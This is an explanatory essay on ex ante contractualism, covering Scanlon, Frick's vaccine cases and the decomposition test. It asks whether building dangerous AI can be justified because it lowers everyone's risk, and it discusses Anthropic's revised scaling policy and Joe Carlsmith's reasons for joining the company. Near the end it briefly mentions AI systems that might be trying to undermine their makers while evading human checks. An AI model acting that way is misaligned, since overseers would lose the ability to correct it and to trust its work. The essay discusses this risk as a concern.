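# Ex ante contractualism and whether lowering everyone's risk justifies building dangerous AI

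## What does it take to justify a risk to each person?

Contractualism is the view that our actions must be justifiable to each person they affect. The term can cover any moral theory based on a contract or agreement, but in its narrower sense it refers to the theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon starts from the objections that individuals could make on their own behalf, whereas utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, regardless of who enjoys it.

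Most acts that can harm people are not certain to. Drivers and airlines cannot say in advance whom, if anyone, they will hurt, and contractualists disagree about what a person may object to before anyone knows who will be harmed. One view, ex ante contractualism (from the Latin for "beforehand"), holds that the strength of a person's complaint about an act depends on the prospects the act gives them before its outcome is known. Philosophers have mostly debated this view using vaccines, roads and aircraft, but it now also bears on building dangerous AI systems.

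### Scanlon's test

In Scanlon's formula, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, an act is wrong if any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement" would forbid it. The agreement is hypothetical, so whether torture is permissible depends on whether someone could reasonably reject a principle that permits it, not on whether its victim protests. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement, whereas he thinks it rests on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles.

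Every principle burdens somebody, so bearing a burden is not enough to make it reasonable to reject one. The person must also consider the burdens that the alternatives would place on others. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) gives this rule its usual name, the Greater Burden Principle: nobody can reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Suppose a passer-by sees a child drowning in a pond. Under a principle that lets passers-by walk on, the child dies. Under one that requires a rescue, the passer-by loses a little time and gets wet shoes. The child can therefore reasonably reject the first principle, but the passer-by cannot reasonably reject the second.

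Scanlon applies the test to principles rather than to single acts. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Grey could give White an organ, which would take a few years off Grey's life and add many more to White's. If only those years counted, White could reject any principle that allowed Grey to keep the organ. Scanlon replies that we must also consider what it would be like to live under a principle that required such transfers. If everyone had to give up an organ whenever someone else would gain more years from it, nobody could count on keeping any organ, and White might soon have to pass on the one he had just received. Scanlon thinks this makes White's reason for rejecting the principle insufficient, though he grants that others may dispute it.

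A complaint can also be about something other than well-being. A person can object to a rule that assigns burdens by race, even if a lottery would have left them just as badly off, because the rule fails to respect people by treating race as a reason to burden them.

Scanlon counts only *generic reasons*, the reasons that anyone in a given position would have, because a test that depended on each person's tastes would never settle anything. Generic reasons include avoiding injury, being able to trust others and having some control over one's own life. His example is a fortunate family, the Joneses, who are unlikely ever to need help from strangers. Their luck gives them no special ground for rejecting a duty of mutual aid, because the relevant reason is the general importance of being able to get help if one needs it.

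In a harder example, a city must dig up hazardous waste near people's homes. If officials publish warnings, most residents will stay indoors, but one, whom philosophers call Curious, will climb the barrier because the warning makes her curious. A secret excavation would have been safer for her. Contractualists answer that she still cannot reasonably reject the policy of warning people, because people in general have good reason to want control over the dangers they face and to want officials not to hide those dangers.

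### One complaint at a time

Contractualists traditionally compare complaints one by one. A person can object to a principle only because of what it does to him or her, not on behalf of a group. This rules out *aggregation*, which means adding up many people's smaller claims so that together they outweigh one person's larger claim.

Scanlon illustrated the ban with the transmitter room case. Jones, a technician, has had an accident in the room from which a television company is broadcasting a World Cup football match to millions of viewers. He is in great pain, and his rescuers would have to interrupt the broadcast to free him. A utilitarian would add up the harms. Suppose Jones's pain counts for 100,000 units and each viewer's lost minutes of football for one. Fifty thousand viewers would then be too few to justify leaving the transmitter on, but two million would be enough. For a contractualist,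 the number of viewers makes no difference. Each viewer can complain only of missing part of a match, while Jones can complain of something far worse, so no viewer can reasonably reject a principle that requires the rescuers to free him at once.

The ban on adding up claims looks less attractive when the smaller claims are themselves grave. Parfit's discussion of aggregation suggests a choice between sparing one person a hundred years of agony and sparing a million people a hundred years minus a day each. The one person has the strongest individual complaint, by a single day, so a strict contractualist would have to spare that person and let the million suffer. Equal claims cause trouble too. A lifeguard can reach either five swimmers on one rock or one swimmer on another before the tide covers both. Each of the six stands to lose their life, and the five cannot appeal to their number, because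 none of them individually suffers the deaths of the other four. Some philosophers have concluded that the lifeguard should toss a coin.

In his 2025 paper, Scanlon says he was wrong to bar aggregation altogether. He attributes the mistake to comparing each person's complaint with only the strongest complaint on the other side. On his revised view, equal complaints counterbalance one another. The lone swimmer's complaint counterbalances that of one of the five but not those of the other four, so the lifeguard must go to the five, and each of them can reject a principle that allows anything else. The ground for rejecting a principle must still be one person's own complaint, and other people's reasons count only as considerations against rejecting it.

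Scanlon's verdict on Jones stays the same, but his explanation has changed. He now says that a stranger's momentary enjoyment is not relevant to a decision about whether to leave someone in great pain, and that reasons add up only if they are relevant. When the company chooses an hour for routine maintenance, however, the viewers' enjoyment and their number both count. He admits that he has no general account of relevance and that judging it is broadly a moral matter, which weakens the theory's claim to explain right and wrong by something more basic. The ban on aggregation is therefore narrower. Many trivial gains still cannot justify one person's grave loss, but numbers matter when each person stands to lose as much.

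### Why risk is hard for contractualists

In all of these cases the rescuer knows what will happen to whom. People rarely know this in real life, so a theory that covered only certain harm would cover very little. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, cites Barbara Fried's remark that even someone who aims a gun at another person's head and pulls the trigger is not certain to do harm, since the gun may misfire or be empty.

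In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob lives in a large city, where he drives to work, drives out of town at weekends and buys goods that other people have driven there. While he is walking his dog, a sober, careful driver who is within the speed limit hits and kills him. For Bob, an early death outweighs all the benefits of driving, so he seems to have a reason to reject any principle that permits driving. Nobody on the other side has an equally strong reason, since an inconvenient life without cars is better than no life. The same reasoning applies to aviation and to building bridges. Across a large population and over a lifetime, any activity that carries some danger is virtually certain to kill someone, so by this reasoning contractualists would have to condemn nearly everything that people do on a large scale.

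A utilitarian can simply weigh the expected deaths against the benefits. A contractualist who left all questions of risk to the utilitarian would give up most of morality. Scanlon's own reply in 1998 was that someone who has taken reasonable care does no wrong if an accident happens anyway. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, doubts that this can work so long as victims may cite the harm they actually suffer, because the burden of taking further care, or of giving up a valuable activity, would not outweigh a premature death.

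Contractualists disagree about how much weight a complaint like Bob's carries. To see how they differ, suppose ten million people have an illness that will leave each of them walking on crutches for life. A drug cures the illness but kills about one patient in a million, and no test can identify those patients beforehand. If all ten million take it, about ten will die, and the chance that at least one dies is above 99.99 percent.

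*Ex post contractualism* (from the Latin for "afterwards") is the view that the strength of a complaint depends on the harm a person ends up suffering, with no discount for how unlikely it was. Each patient who dies therefore has a complaint based on the loss of a whole life. If the drug were withheld, patients could complain only of the crutches. Death is the greater burden, so it is wrong to give out the drug. Officials can reach this conclusion before anyone dies, because they can be almost sure that somebody will have that complaint, even though they cannot say who.

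On the ex ante view, each patient has to weigh the drug by its prospects before anyone takes it. The complaint against dying is therefore discounted by the chance of dying, which is one in a million. A patient who is refused the drug is certain to need crutches, and so has a much stronger complaint. Rüger, discussing a similar choice between vaccines, assigns 10 to full health, 8 to life with one paralysed leg and 0 to death. On that scale, each patient's expected level is 9.99999 with the drug and 8 without it. Officials may therefore give out the drug, and would wrong the patients by withholding it.

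The ex ante verdict on the drug is surely the sensible one, but the reasoning behind it should worry a contractualist. Multiplying the two expected levels by ten million gives the totals that a utilitarian would compare, and the drug again comes out better. Whenever everyone faces the same prospects, the expected total is one person's expectation times the number of people, so the option with the best expectation for each person also has the highest expected total.

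James presents the two problems as a dilemma. If contractualists allow people to object on the basis of actual outcomes, they can hardly justify the risks that most public policy creates, and they end up as far from ordinary moral judgement as the utilitarians they criticise. If they look only at expected outcomes, it becomes unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis. James still chooses this second, ex ante version, which Johann Frick has worked out in detail and Scanlon has since come to favour. He thinks it can avoid becoming cost-benefit analysis. On his account, an official may use a rule that adds up costs and benefits only if everyone can expect to benefit from it and no one has a reasonable complaint against the particular risks they have to run, which are conditions that utilitarians do not impose.

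The condition matters when people's prospects differ. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Jeb is an Amish farmer who wants nothing from modern life and lives under a flight path that nobody consulted him about. Debris from a passing aircraft kills him. Unlike Bob, Jeb had a complaint even before the accident, because air travel exposed him to a small risk of death and gave him no benefit. An ex ante contractualist who accepts this complaint may have to forbid flying. One reply is to widen the principle to a general permission for activities with small risks. Such a permission is part of a society that lets people pursue their own aims, and Jeb benefits from living in that society because it lets him farm in his own way. How convincing this reply is depends on how widely one may draw the principle, since a principle about air travel alone still leaves Jeb worse off.

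Jeb can object because flying makes his prospects worse. Suppose an AI developer says it lowers everyone's chance of dying by building a dangerous system before less careful rivals do. If that is true of each person, who could reasonably object?

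## Why judge a risk by each person's prospects before the outcome is known?

If the strength of a complaint depends on prospects, nobody has a complaint against an act that improves everyone's prospects. An ex ante contractualist has to explain why this stays true even after the act has killed someone. When Scanlon first set out his theory, he did not think it stayed true.

### Scanlon's change of position

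In a passage of *What We Owe to Each Other* reproduced in the discussion-forum thread *Risks and impositions*, Scanlon considers a principle that lets people go ahead with dangerous projects if they take a certain level of care. He thinks it obvious why someone badly hurt by such a project despite that care would reject the principle. But people who stand to gain from the projects may have good reason to object to stricter rules. For Scanlon, the probability of harm affects how much care people must take, but a low probability doesn't weaken the injured person's complaint.

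James doubted that, on this reply, any level of care short of giving up the activity would be enough. Suppose a town has a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, and careful drivers still kill a few pedestrians each year. At 20, some of those pedestrians would live, and each driver would lose a few minutes a day, so the town must lower the limit. But careful drivers will sometimes kill people at 20 as well, so the town must lower it again, and so on until nobody drives. Suikkanen cites critical discussions of Scanlon's reply by Elizabeth Ashford and James Lenman.

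Scanlon returned to risk while defending his account of responsibility, which rests on the value people get from being able to choose. Alex Voorhoeve had objected to that account, and Zofia Stemplowska had responded to the objection. In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska*, Scanlon (2013) argued that the problem in Voorhoeve's example concerned how contractualism takes risk into account. According to Rüger, Scanlon has since changed his position on risk, and credits an early version of an article by Johann Frick. Suikkanen also counts the 2013 reply as an endorsement of the ex ante view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says more cautiously that most contractualists, including Scanlon, now favour either the ex ante view or a hybrid of the two. Anyone who cites Scanlon for the ex post view should therefore cite the 1998 book and add that he later moved away from that view.

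In 1998 Scanlon resisted the ex ante view because he thought it would allow a society to force randomly chosen people into dangerous medical experiments. He later accepted the view, but anyone who does so still needs an answer to that case.

### Frick's vaccines

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, makes the case for judging by prospects with a choice between vaccines. A virus will kill a million young children unless officials act. They can produce only one vaccine, and they will give it to every child. They have two to choose from:

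- The *partial vaccine* saves every child's life, but the virus will still paralyse one of each child's legs, so all of them will walk on crutches for life.
- The *risky vaccine* gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping the virus unharmed. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it does nothing for a given child, who then dies. One child's result has no bearing on another's.

If officials choose the risky vaccine, they should expect about a thousand deaths, and the number will almost certainly fall between 900 and 1,100. An ex post contractualist compares the death of one of these children, whom Frick calls "luckless", with a paralysed leg, the worst that any child suffers under the partial vaccine. Officials would then have to choose the partial vaccine and leave a million children on crutches. Suikkanen finds this counterintuitive, since we think it acceptable to immunise children against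 serious but non-fatal diseases even when the injections may kill a few of them.

The argument begins with a case in which only one child, Ann, has the virus and her guardian cares only about what is best for her. On Rüger's scale from 0 to 10, the partial vaccine gives Ann 8 and the risky vaccine gives her an expected 9.99, so the guardian should choose the risky one. The same would be true if life on crutches had any other score below 9.99.

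Now suppose a second child, Ben, catches the virus. His illness changes neither Ann's options nor her odds, so her guardian has no reason to choose differently, and Ben's guardian will reason the same way. The same is true for each additional child, up to a million. If officials chose the partial vaccine, they would be giving each child a vaccine that the child's own guardian, thinking only of that child, would have turned down. If they choose the risky vaccine, they can tell every family, including those whose child died, that they did what was best for that child given what anyone knew at the time.

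Economists call a change that improves at least one person's prospects and worsens nobody's an *ex ante Pareto improvement*. Rüger thinks the argument supports the principle that we should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected well-being than any alternative. Under this principle, the risky vaccine is obligatory as well as permissible.

The argument never adds one child's interests to another's, but the number of deaths still matters because it affects each child's odds. If the risky vaccine failed for 300,000 of the million children, each child's expected level would be 7 and every guardian would prefer the crutches. Frick calls this counting the numbers without aggregating. A utilitarian would reach the same verdict by comparing totals, but a contractualist can justify it to each child separately.

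Ex post contractualists answer that officials can be sure some child will die and that not knowing the child's name is no excuse. Some of them let a victim cite the whole harm only when somebody is certain to suffer it. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, objects that this makes too much depend on freak possibilities. Suppose a coin toss will benefit A and harm B if it lands heads, and do the reverse if it lands tails. Somebody seems certain to suffer, so an ex post contractualist might forbid the toss even though both people stand to gain from it on average. But the coin could land on its edge and harm nobody, so harm isn't certain after all and the toss becomes permissible, though nothing important has changed. Likewise, the risky vaccine has a chance, smaller than one in 10 to the power of 434, of saving all million children, and it would be absurd for the verdict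 to depend on that chance.

Ex post contractualists can avoid this by discounting a complaint by the chance that nobody suffers the harm. For the risky vaccine the discount is negligible, so they still have to choose the vaccine that leaves children on crutches. They then disagree with Frick about whose complaints count. He asks what each particular child can object to, while they also count the complaint of whichever child turns out worst off.

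By his reasoning, the bereaved families have little to object to afterwards, because if the risk was justifiable to their child, the outcome does not change that. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists therefore cannot explain why anyone owes such victims compensation.

### Why known victims change the verdict

Frick then considers a *selective vaccine* that officials could produce instead of the risky one. It fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for the other thousand, who have a particular genotype and whom Frick calls "doomed". Officials know exactly which children these are.

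| Vaccine | Prospects of each child | Expected deaths | Total expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 8 for every child | 0 | 8 million |
| Risky | 9.99 for every child | 1,000 | 9.99 million |
| Selective | 10 for 999,000 children, 0 for 1,000 known children | 1,000 | 9.99 million |

A utilitarian has no reason to prefer the risky vaccine to the selective one, since their totals are the same, and would choose either over the partial vaccine. An ex post contractualist would choose the partial vaccine and, according to Rüger, would probably be indifferent between the other two, because children die under both. Frick ranks the risky vaccine first, the partial one second and the selective one last. The partial vaccine ranks above the selective one because a doomed child gets 8 from the partial vaccine and 0 from the selective one, while a child with the ordinary genotype gives up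 only 2 under the partial vaccine, so the doomed child has the stronger complaint.

He distinguishes knowing that someone will die from knowing which person will die. When a doomed child's guardian asks what the selective vaccine offers that child, officials must answer that it offers nothing. They cannot reply that the child had a good chance, because they knew otherwise when they chose.

This makes the view different from choosing behind a *veil of ignorance*, the philosopher John Rawls's device of having people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. Behind a veil, the doomed children would not know they were doomed, so each child would seem to have a 999 in 1,000 chance with the selective vaccine, and everyone would prefer it to the partial one. Critics sometimes complain that ex ante contractualism hides information from people in this way and so fails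 to give each person separate concern. But nothing is hidden from anyone in the case of the risky vaccine, since no one knows which children it will fail.

The answer is less clear when the information exists but is hard to get. Frick considers a version in which an expensive test could identify the children for whom the vaccine will fail. He thinks officials may skip the test and use the vaccine, because there are limits on how much they must spend to learn more about each child, and on their evidence the vaccine is very likely to help any given one. Steuwer disagrees. Contractualists ask whether an act is justifiable to each person, and because that question is already idealised, he thinks it should not matter whether officials know a victim's name. He would count a child's complaint in full if the child's genes have already settled that the vaccine will fail, and would discount complaints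 only where the outcome is still a matter of chance in the world itself. Objections on behalf of statistical victims, people who will foreseeably be harmed but whom nobody can identify beforehand, often depend on how this disagreement is resolved.

### When helping one person means not helping another

In the risky vaccine case, the same choice gives everybody the best prospects. Often, though, different choices are best for different people, and the ex ante view then favours the individual with the most at stake, even if helping others would save more lives.

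In another of Frick's cases, a miner will die underground unless the mine's owners rescue him. The money for the rescue could instead make the mine safer for the 100 other people who work there, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent and saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue the miner. If only one other person, Bob, worked in the mine, almost everyone would save the miner from certain death rather than cut Bob's risk by two percentage points. Adding 99 more workers doesn't increase Bob's stake, and none of them has a larger stake than he does, so nobody has a claim as strong as the trapped miner's.

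He thinks that ex post contractualists must choose the safety work, because two victims would each have a complaint equal to the trapped miner's. He accuses them of bringing aggregation back in, because they treat the complaint of whoever dies later as stronger on the grounds that a hundred people share the risk, even though each of the hundred faces only a small one.

Rüger defends the ex post side. Two deaths is only the average, and he calculates that the chance of at least two is about 60 percent. An ex post contractualist could take that uncertainty into account and still rescue the trapped miner. He also thinks adding up these risks differs from adding up headaches, because no one suffers the sum of a thousand headaches, whereas the combined risk in the mine will probably end in the death of a real person.

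Frick admits that his view goes too far when the numbers grow. If a thousand other people worked in the mine, the safety work would save about twenty lives, and he thinks there is some number of expected deaths at which the owners should let the trapped miner die. Contractualism alone cannot explain why, so he supplements it with a concern for overall well-being. Justifiability to each person then becomes one of several things that make acts right. Rüger finds this too convenient, because an ex post contractualist could do the same and argue that, although the partial vaccine minimises the strongest complaint, leaving a million children on crutches is too great a loss to accept. If both sides may appeal to overall well-being whenever their theory gives the wrong answer, the vaccine case no longer favours the ex ante view so clearly.

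The same conflict appears in public health, where the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed to a tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. Suppose a hospital can treat 100 patients and cut each one's risk of dying from 20 to 10 percent, which saves ten lives. For the same money, a health campaign could cut the risk for 100,000 healthy people from 1 percent to 0.95 percent, which saves fifty. Each patient stands to gain two hundred times as much as each healthy person, so an ex ante contractualist would treat the patients. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that the view captures our intuitions in many such cases, whichever interpretation of probability we adopt. He also thinks that it may be impossible to square the view with all our intuitions and that it may supply only part of an ethics of risk, and the mine with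 a thousand workers is a good reason to agree.

### How early is "beforehand"?

So far, "before the outcome" has meant when officials choose a vaccine. But people could also judge a principle long before anyone has to apply it, and they may then reach a different verdict. Suppose rescuers can save either one person from death or a hundred people from losing a limb. Suikkanen explains how an ex ante contractualist can favour saving the hundred. Before anyone adopts a principle for such emergencies, each person is far more likely to be among the hundred than to be the one facing death, so a principle of saving the hundred gives everyone better prospects. When the rescuers arrive, however, only one identifiable person faces death, and that person has the strongest complaint.

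If we always judged principles from the earlier moment, the doomed children would also lose their complaint. Years before the virus appeared, no family would have known that its child had the fatal genotype, so every family could have welcomed a principle favouring the selective vaccine. To protect the doomed children, officials have to use the information they have when they act.

Frances Kamm's ambulance cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, show the difference in timing more clearly. A city could let its ambulances speed whenever this will save five patients for every pedestrian they kill. It could also forbid drivers to brake for a pedestrian they can see if the delay would kill the five patients on board. Many people accept the speeding policy and reject the ban on braking, although the exchange of lives is the same. Asking everyone to accept a policy that will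 predictably kill some pedestrians is different from asking the pedestrian in front of the ambulance to die. Some contractualists, including James Lenman in *Contractualism and Risk Imposition* (2008), respond with a hybrid view, on which both people's prospects and what actually happens to them can matter.

Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that hybrid views give implausible results when some people know their fate and others do not. A person who is sure to suffer a modest harm can then take priority over a crowd in which somebody will certainly suffer a much worse one.

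Aaron James judges acts only by people's prospects before the outcome is known, and he accepts the uncomfortable consequence that ex ante contractualists must deny moral luck. On their view, chance can never make one act more wrong than another. If two drivers take equal care and one hits a child, neither has acted worse than the other.

Rahul Kumar, another defender of the ex ante view, holds in *Risking and Wronging* (2015) that contractualists should follow whichever principle is most acceptable to the person who finds it least acceptable. Under that rule, a risk must do more than benefit people on average. Kumar supplied the model for Jeb, the Amish farmer under the flight path, whose prospects get worse so that other people can fly. The argument from the single child cannot justify to Jeb the flights overhead, because no guardian acting only for him would choose them.

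### Drawing lots for medical experiments

Scanlon turned against the ex ante view because of a case in which everyone's prospects improve. In this case, a rule allows the state to pick a tiny minority at random and subject them, against their will, to painful and dangerous experiments. If the experiments kill 100 people in a country of ten million and the knowledge gained prevents 10,000 early deaths, each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying as a subject, but their chance of an early death from disease falls by 1 in 1,000. Overall, each person's risk of an early death falls by 99 in 100,000.

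Before the lots are drawn, nobody can complain that a rule of seizing people by lottery for lethal experiments makes their prospects worse. If we must always choose what improves everyone's prospects, refusing the rule would even be wrong. Yet seizing people for such experiments is one of the clearest cases of wrongdoing, and contractualists say their theory protects individuals from being sacrificed for the general good.

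An ex ante contractualist might reply that the figures omit the burden of living under the rule. People would know that the state might select them for the experiments, and they have good reason to want control over what others do to their bodies. As in Scanlon's answer to Parfit about organs, everybody bears this burden, so it needs no discount for probability. The reply has some force, but it depends on how large the burden is. If the experiments prevented a million early deaths instead of 10,000, the gain in prospects might outweigh it, but many people would still think the experiments wrong.

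### The decomposition test

Frick replies with the *decomposition test*, which requires a risky plan to be justifiable to each person at every stage, not only at the outset. Whoever carries out a step of the plan owes a justification to everyone affected at the time, based on what people know by then.

The state can't justify carrying out the lottery for experiments once it has drawn the names. Before the draw, Ann had a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying for a 1 in 1,000 gain. After it, the doctors know that she will die if they go ahead. If they let her and the other subjects go, every other person loses only the 1 in 1,000 improvement. Ann's complaint is about a thousand times stronger than theirs, so the doctors may not take her. The same would be true of anyone whose name came up, so the state knows before the draw that it could not justify going through with the experiments.

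The risky vaccine passes this test. Each child has a 999 in 1,000 chance of full protection both when officials order the vaccine and when a nurse injects it. By the time anyone learns that it has failed for a particular child, no remaining step would sacrifice that child for the others. Ordinary careful driving also passes, because a driver who sees Bob in the road has to brake.

With this test, an ex ante contractualist can distinguish the policy made in advance from the pedestrian in front of the ambulance, as Lenman wanted, without letting the outcome change the strength of earlier complaints. But the test does not settle Kamm's case by itself. A driver who refuses to brake kills an identifiable pedestrian, while braking would let five identifiable patients die. Each of the six stands to lose their life, so if equal complaints counterbalance one another, as Scanlon now thinks, the driver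 should keep going to save the greater number. To get the usual verdict that the driver should brake, a contractualist has to add a further claim, which may well be true, that people have a stronger complaint against someone who kills them than against someone who fails to save them.

Rüger describes a case in which officials have two vaccines, each of which will fail for a different thousand children, but don't know which children. They choose one vaccine at random and then, before giving any injections, recover a list of the children for whom it will fail. If they must justify each step on current information, they have to switch vaccines, because the listed children face certain death with the original choice and only a small risk with the alternative. Rüger objects that switching would be an unnecessary second lottery, since it favours the listed children over others who would die just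 as surely after the switch but whose names nobody knows. Frick could accept the switch, since he already ranks the selective vaccine below the risky one because officials know its victims.

A harder problem is that the test weakens the argument that made the ex ante view attractive. Before the draw, citizens could protest that by forbidding the experiments the state had denied each of them the better prospect, just as families could if officials chose the partial vaccine. One might answer that the vaccine case can be divided into a million separate choices, each of which would make sense if that child were the only one. The experiments cannot be divided this way, because Ann benefits only from experiments on other people, so nobody acting for her would enter her in the lottery if she were the only person in the country. But driving cannot be divided this way either, because Bob gains from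 some other people's trips, and most of the drivers who endanger him are on trips that do him no good. A contractualist who wants to permit driving and forbid the lottery needs something like the decomposition test, and has to accept that some ex ante Pareto improvements are wrong.

The test may also forbid too much. Suppose a country under attack drafts one citizen in fifty by lot. Each conscript has a 10 percent chance of dying, and without an army everyone would have a 2 percent chance. Before the lots are drawn, the draft cuts each person's risk from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. Afterward, a conscript's risk is 8 percentage points higher than it would be with no army, while having no army would raise each civilian's risk by at most 2 points. The reasoning that frees Ann therefore also forbids the state to send the conscript to fight. Some people will welcome that result, but anyone who thinks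 a fair draft can be permissible has to find a relevant difference between the conscript and Ann, such as a duty to share in a common defence.

In other cases the test forbids too little. Suppose that, instead of drawing names, officials secretly release an experimental agent into the air. It will kill one person in 100,000, nobody can predict whom, and what scientists learn will save one in 1,000. The plan passes because the release improves everyone's prospects and is the last step, so no doctor ever has to face a known victim. Yet most people would think it nearly as bad as the lottery. To condemn it, a contractualist has to appeal to people's reasons for wanting control over what others do to them. The protection the test gives therefore depends on how many decisions remain after a plan begins, and a company building dangerous AI would still have many to make.

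## How is building dangerous AI supposed to lower everyone's risk?

Suppose the managers of a company believe that a certain kind of AI system might kill everyone, and they set out to build one. They argue that someone will build it whether or not they do, and that disaster is less likely if a careful company is among the builders. *Preemptive development* means building a dangerous AI system because less careful developers would otherwise build one. Most of the debate concerns superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at almost every intellectual task.

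An ex ante contractualist would need the argument in roughly this form, with the developer speaking:

1. If we do not build this system, other developers will, and they will take less care.
2. Catastrophe is less likely if we build than if we stay out, even after counting how our rivals respond to us.
3. The catastrophe would strike everyone or no one, so whatever makes it less likely improves each person's prospects.
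4. Nobody can reasonably reject an act that improves their own prospects compared with the alternative.
5. So nobody can reasonably reject our building it.

Developers assert the first two premises. The third describes a *fully correlated risk*, such as human extinction. It excludes cases like that of Jeb, the farmer under the flight path, whose prospects get worse while other people's improve. The fourth is the ex ante view without Frick's decomposition test.

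Even if rivals will go ahead anyway, joining them may not help. A second company may add a second dangerous system or frighten the first into hurrying. Most of the argument therefore depends on premise 2, which is a causal claim.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has set out this claim more fully than its rivals. Its founders came from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that they left because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take their concerns seriously. He described the years since as "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI.

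In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic as a middle way. He writes that staying out of AI development would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but he thinks rushing would be reckless. Anthropic is supposed to show that a company can build AI carefully and still make money, so that its rivals have to compete on safety too. He calls this a "race to the top".

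Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, comes close to stating premise 2. He writes that a company run in this way could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. He says it would do this by making its rivals safer, not by "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that its rivals can adopt and risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. It also competes with them for staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

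On this account, Anthropic could lower the risk without being the first to build superintelligence. But Amodei still thinks it matters to get there before authoritarian states, since he also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The same reasoning led Anthropic to change its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the old version, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced that commitment with conditional ones. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest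 protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time*, in remarks quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that unilateral commitments had not seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

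Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

- **It is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
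- **Its competitors are all careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not commit the company to any delay in a close race against less careful rivals, which is the situation the preemptive argument describes. Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April update that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026), in force from July, keeps the passage about the weakest developers setting the pace.

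The change angered some readers. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that if the pledge had always depended on what other companies did, the policy could have said so. The Anthropic employee who wrote the post, and who had pushed for the change, had already addressed this kind of complaint in it, writing that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments but was also responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself.

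The new policy also gives the preemptive argument a name and a procedure. Anthropic defines a "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that the risks from its systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If such an analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. They must also see what Anthropic knows about its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. These are real checks, but the definition treats the risks from other companies as fixed. A developer could add little risk by this measure and still increase the total risk by speeding up other developers.

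Anthropic sometimes slows down alone. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei still considers stopping development altogether infeasible and undesirable, but says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

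### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years studying catastrophic risks from AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He explained the decision in an essay that gives his own views, not the company's. He is much more pessimistic than Amodei, so his essay is a good test of how strong the preemptive argument is for someone who fully accepts the danger.

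Carlsmith thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He says Anthropic, his new employer, has a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important role in it. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person.

He also doesn't think anyone has an adequate plan. In the best one available, as he describes it, developers either get lucky and find that controlling superintelligence doesn't require major scientific advances, or they use weaker AI systems to make those advances very quickly. People would have little experience with these systems and would find it increasingly hard to check their work, and the systems might be trying to undermine their makers. If a failure ended in catastrophe, nobody could learn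 from it and try again.

Carlsmith therefore denies that cures, economic growth and the other direct benefits of advanced AI currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence, no matter who develops it. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a separate argument from those benefits.) Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification is that "someone else will develop it anyways instead". He warns that people can misuse this justification too, for example by saying that others will build it anyway and that they would like to be part of the action.

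He writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to pursue superintelligence with today's knowledge. But it does not follow that Anthropic should shut down alone. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, because a leading developer can set good norms, publish alarming test results, support regulation and do safety research on the most capable models. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

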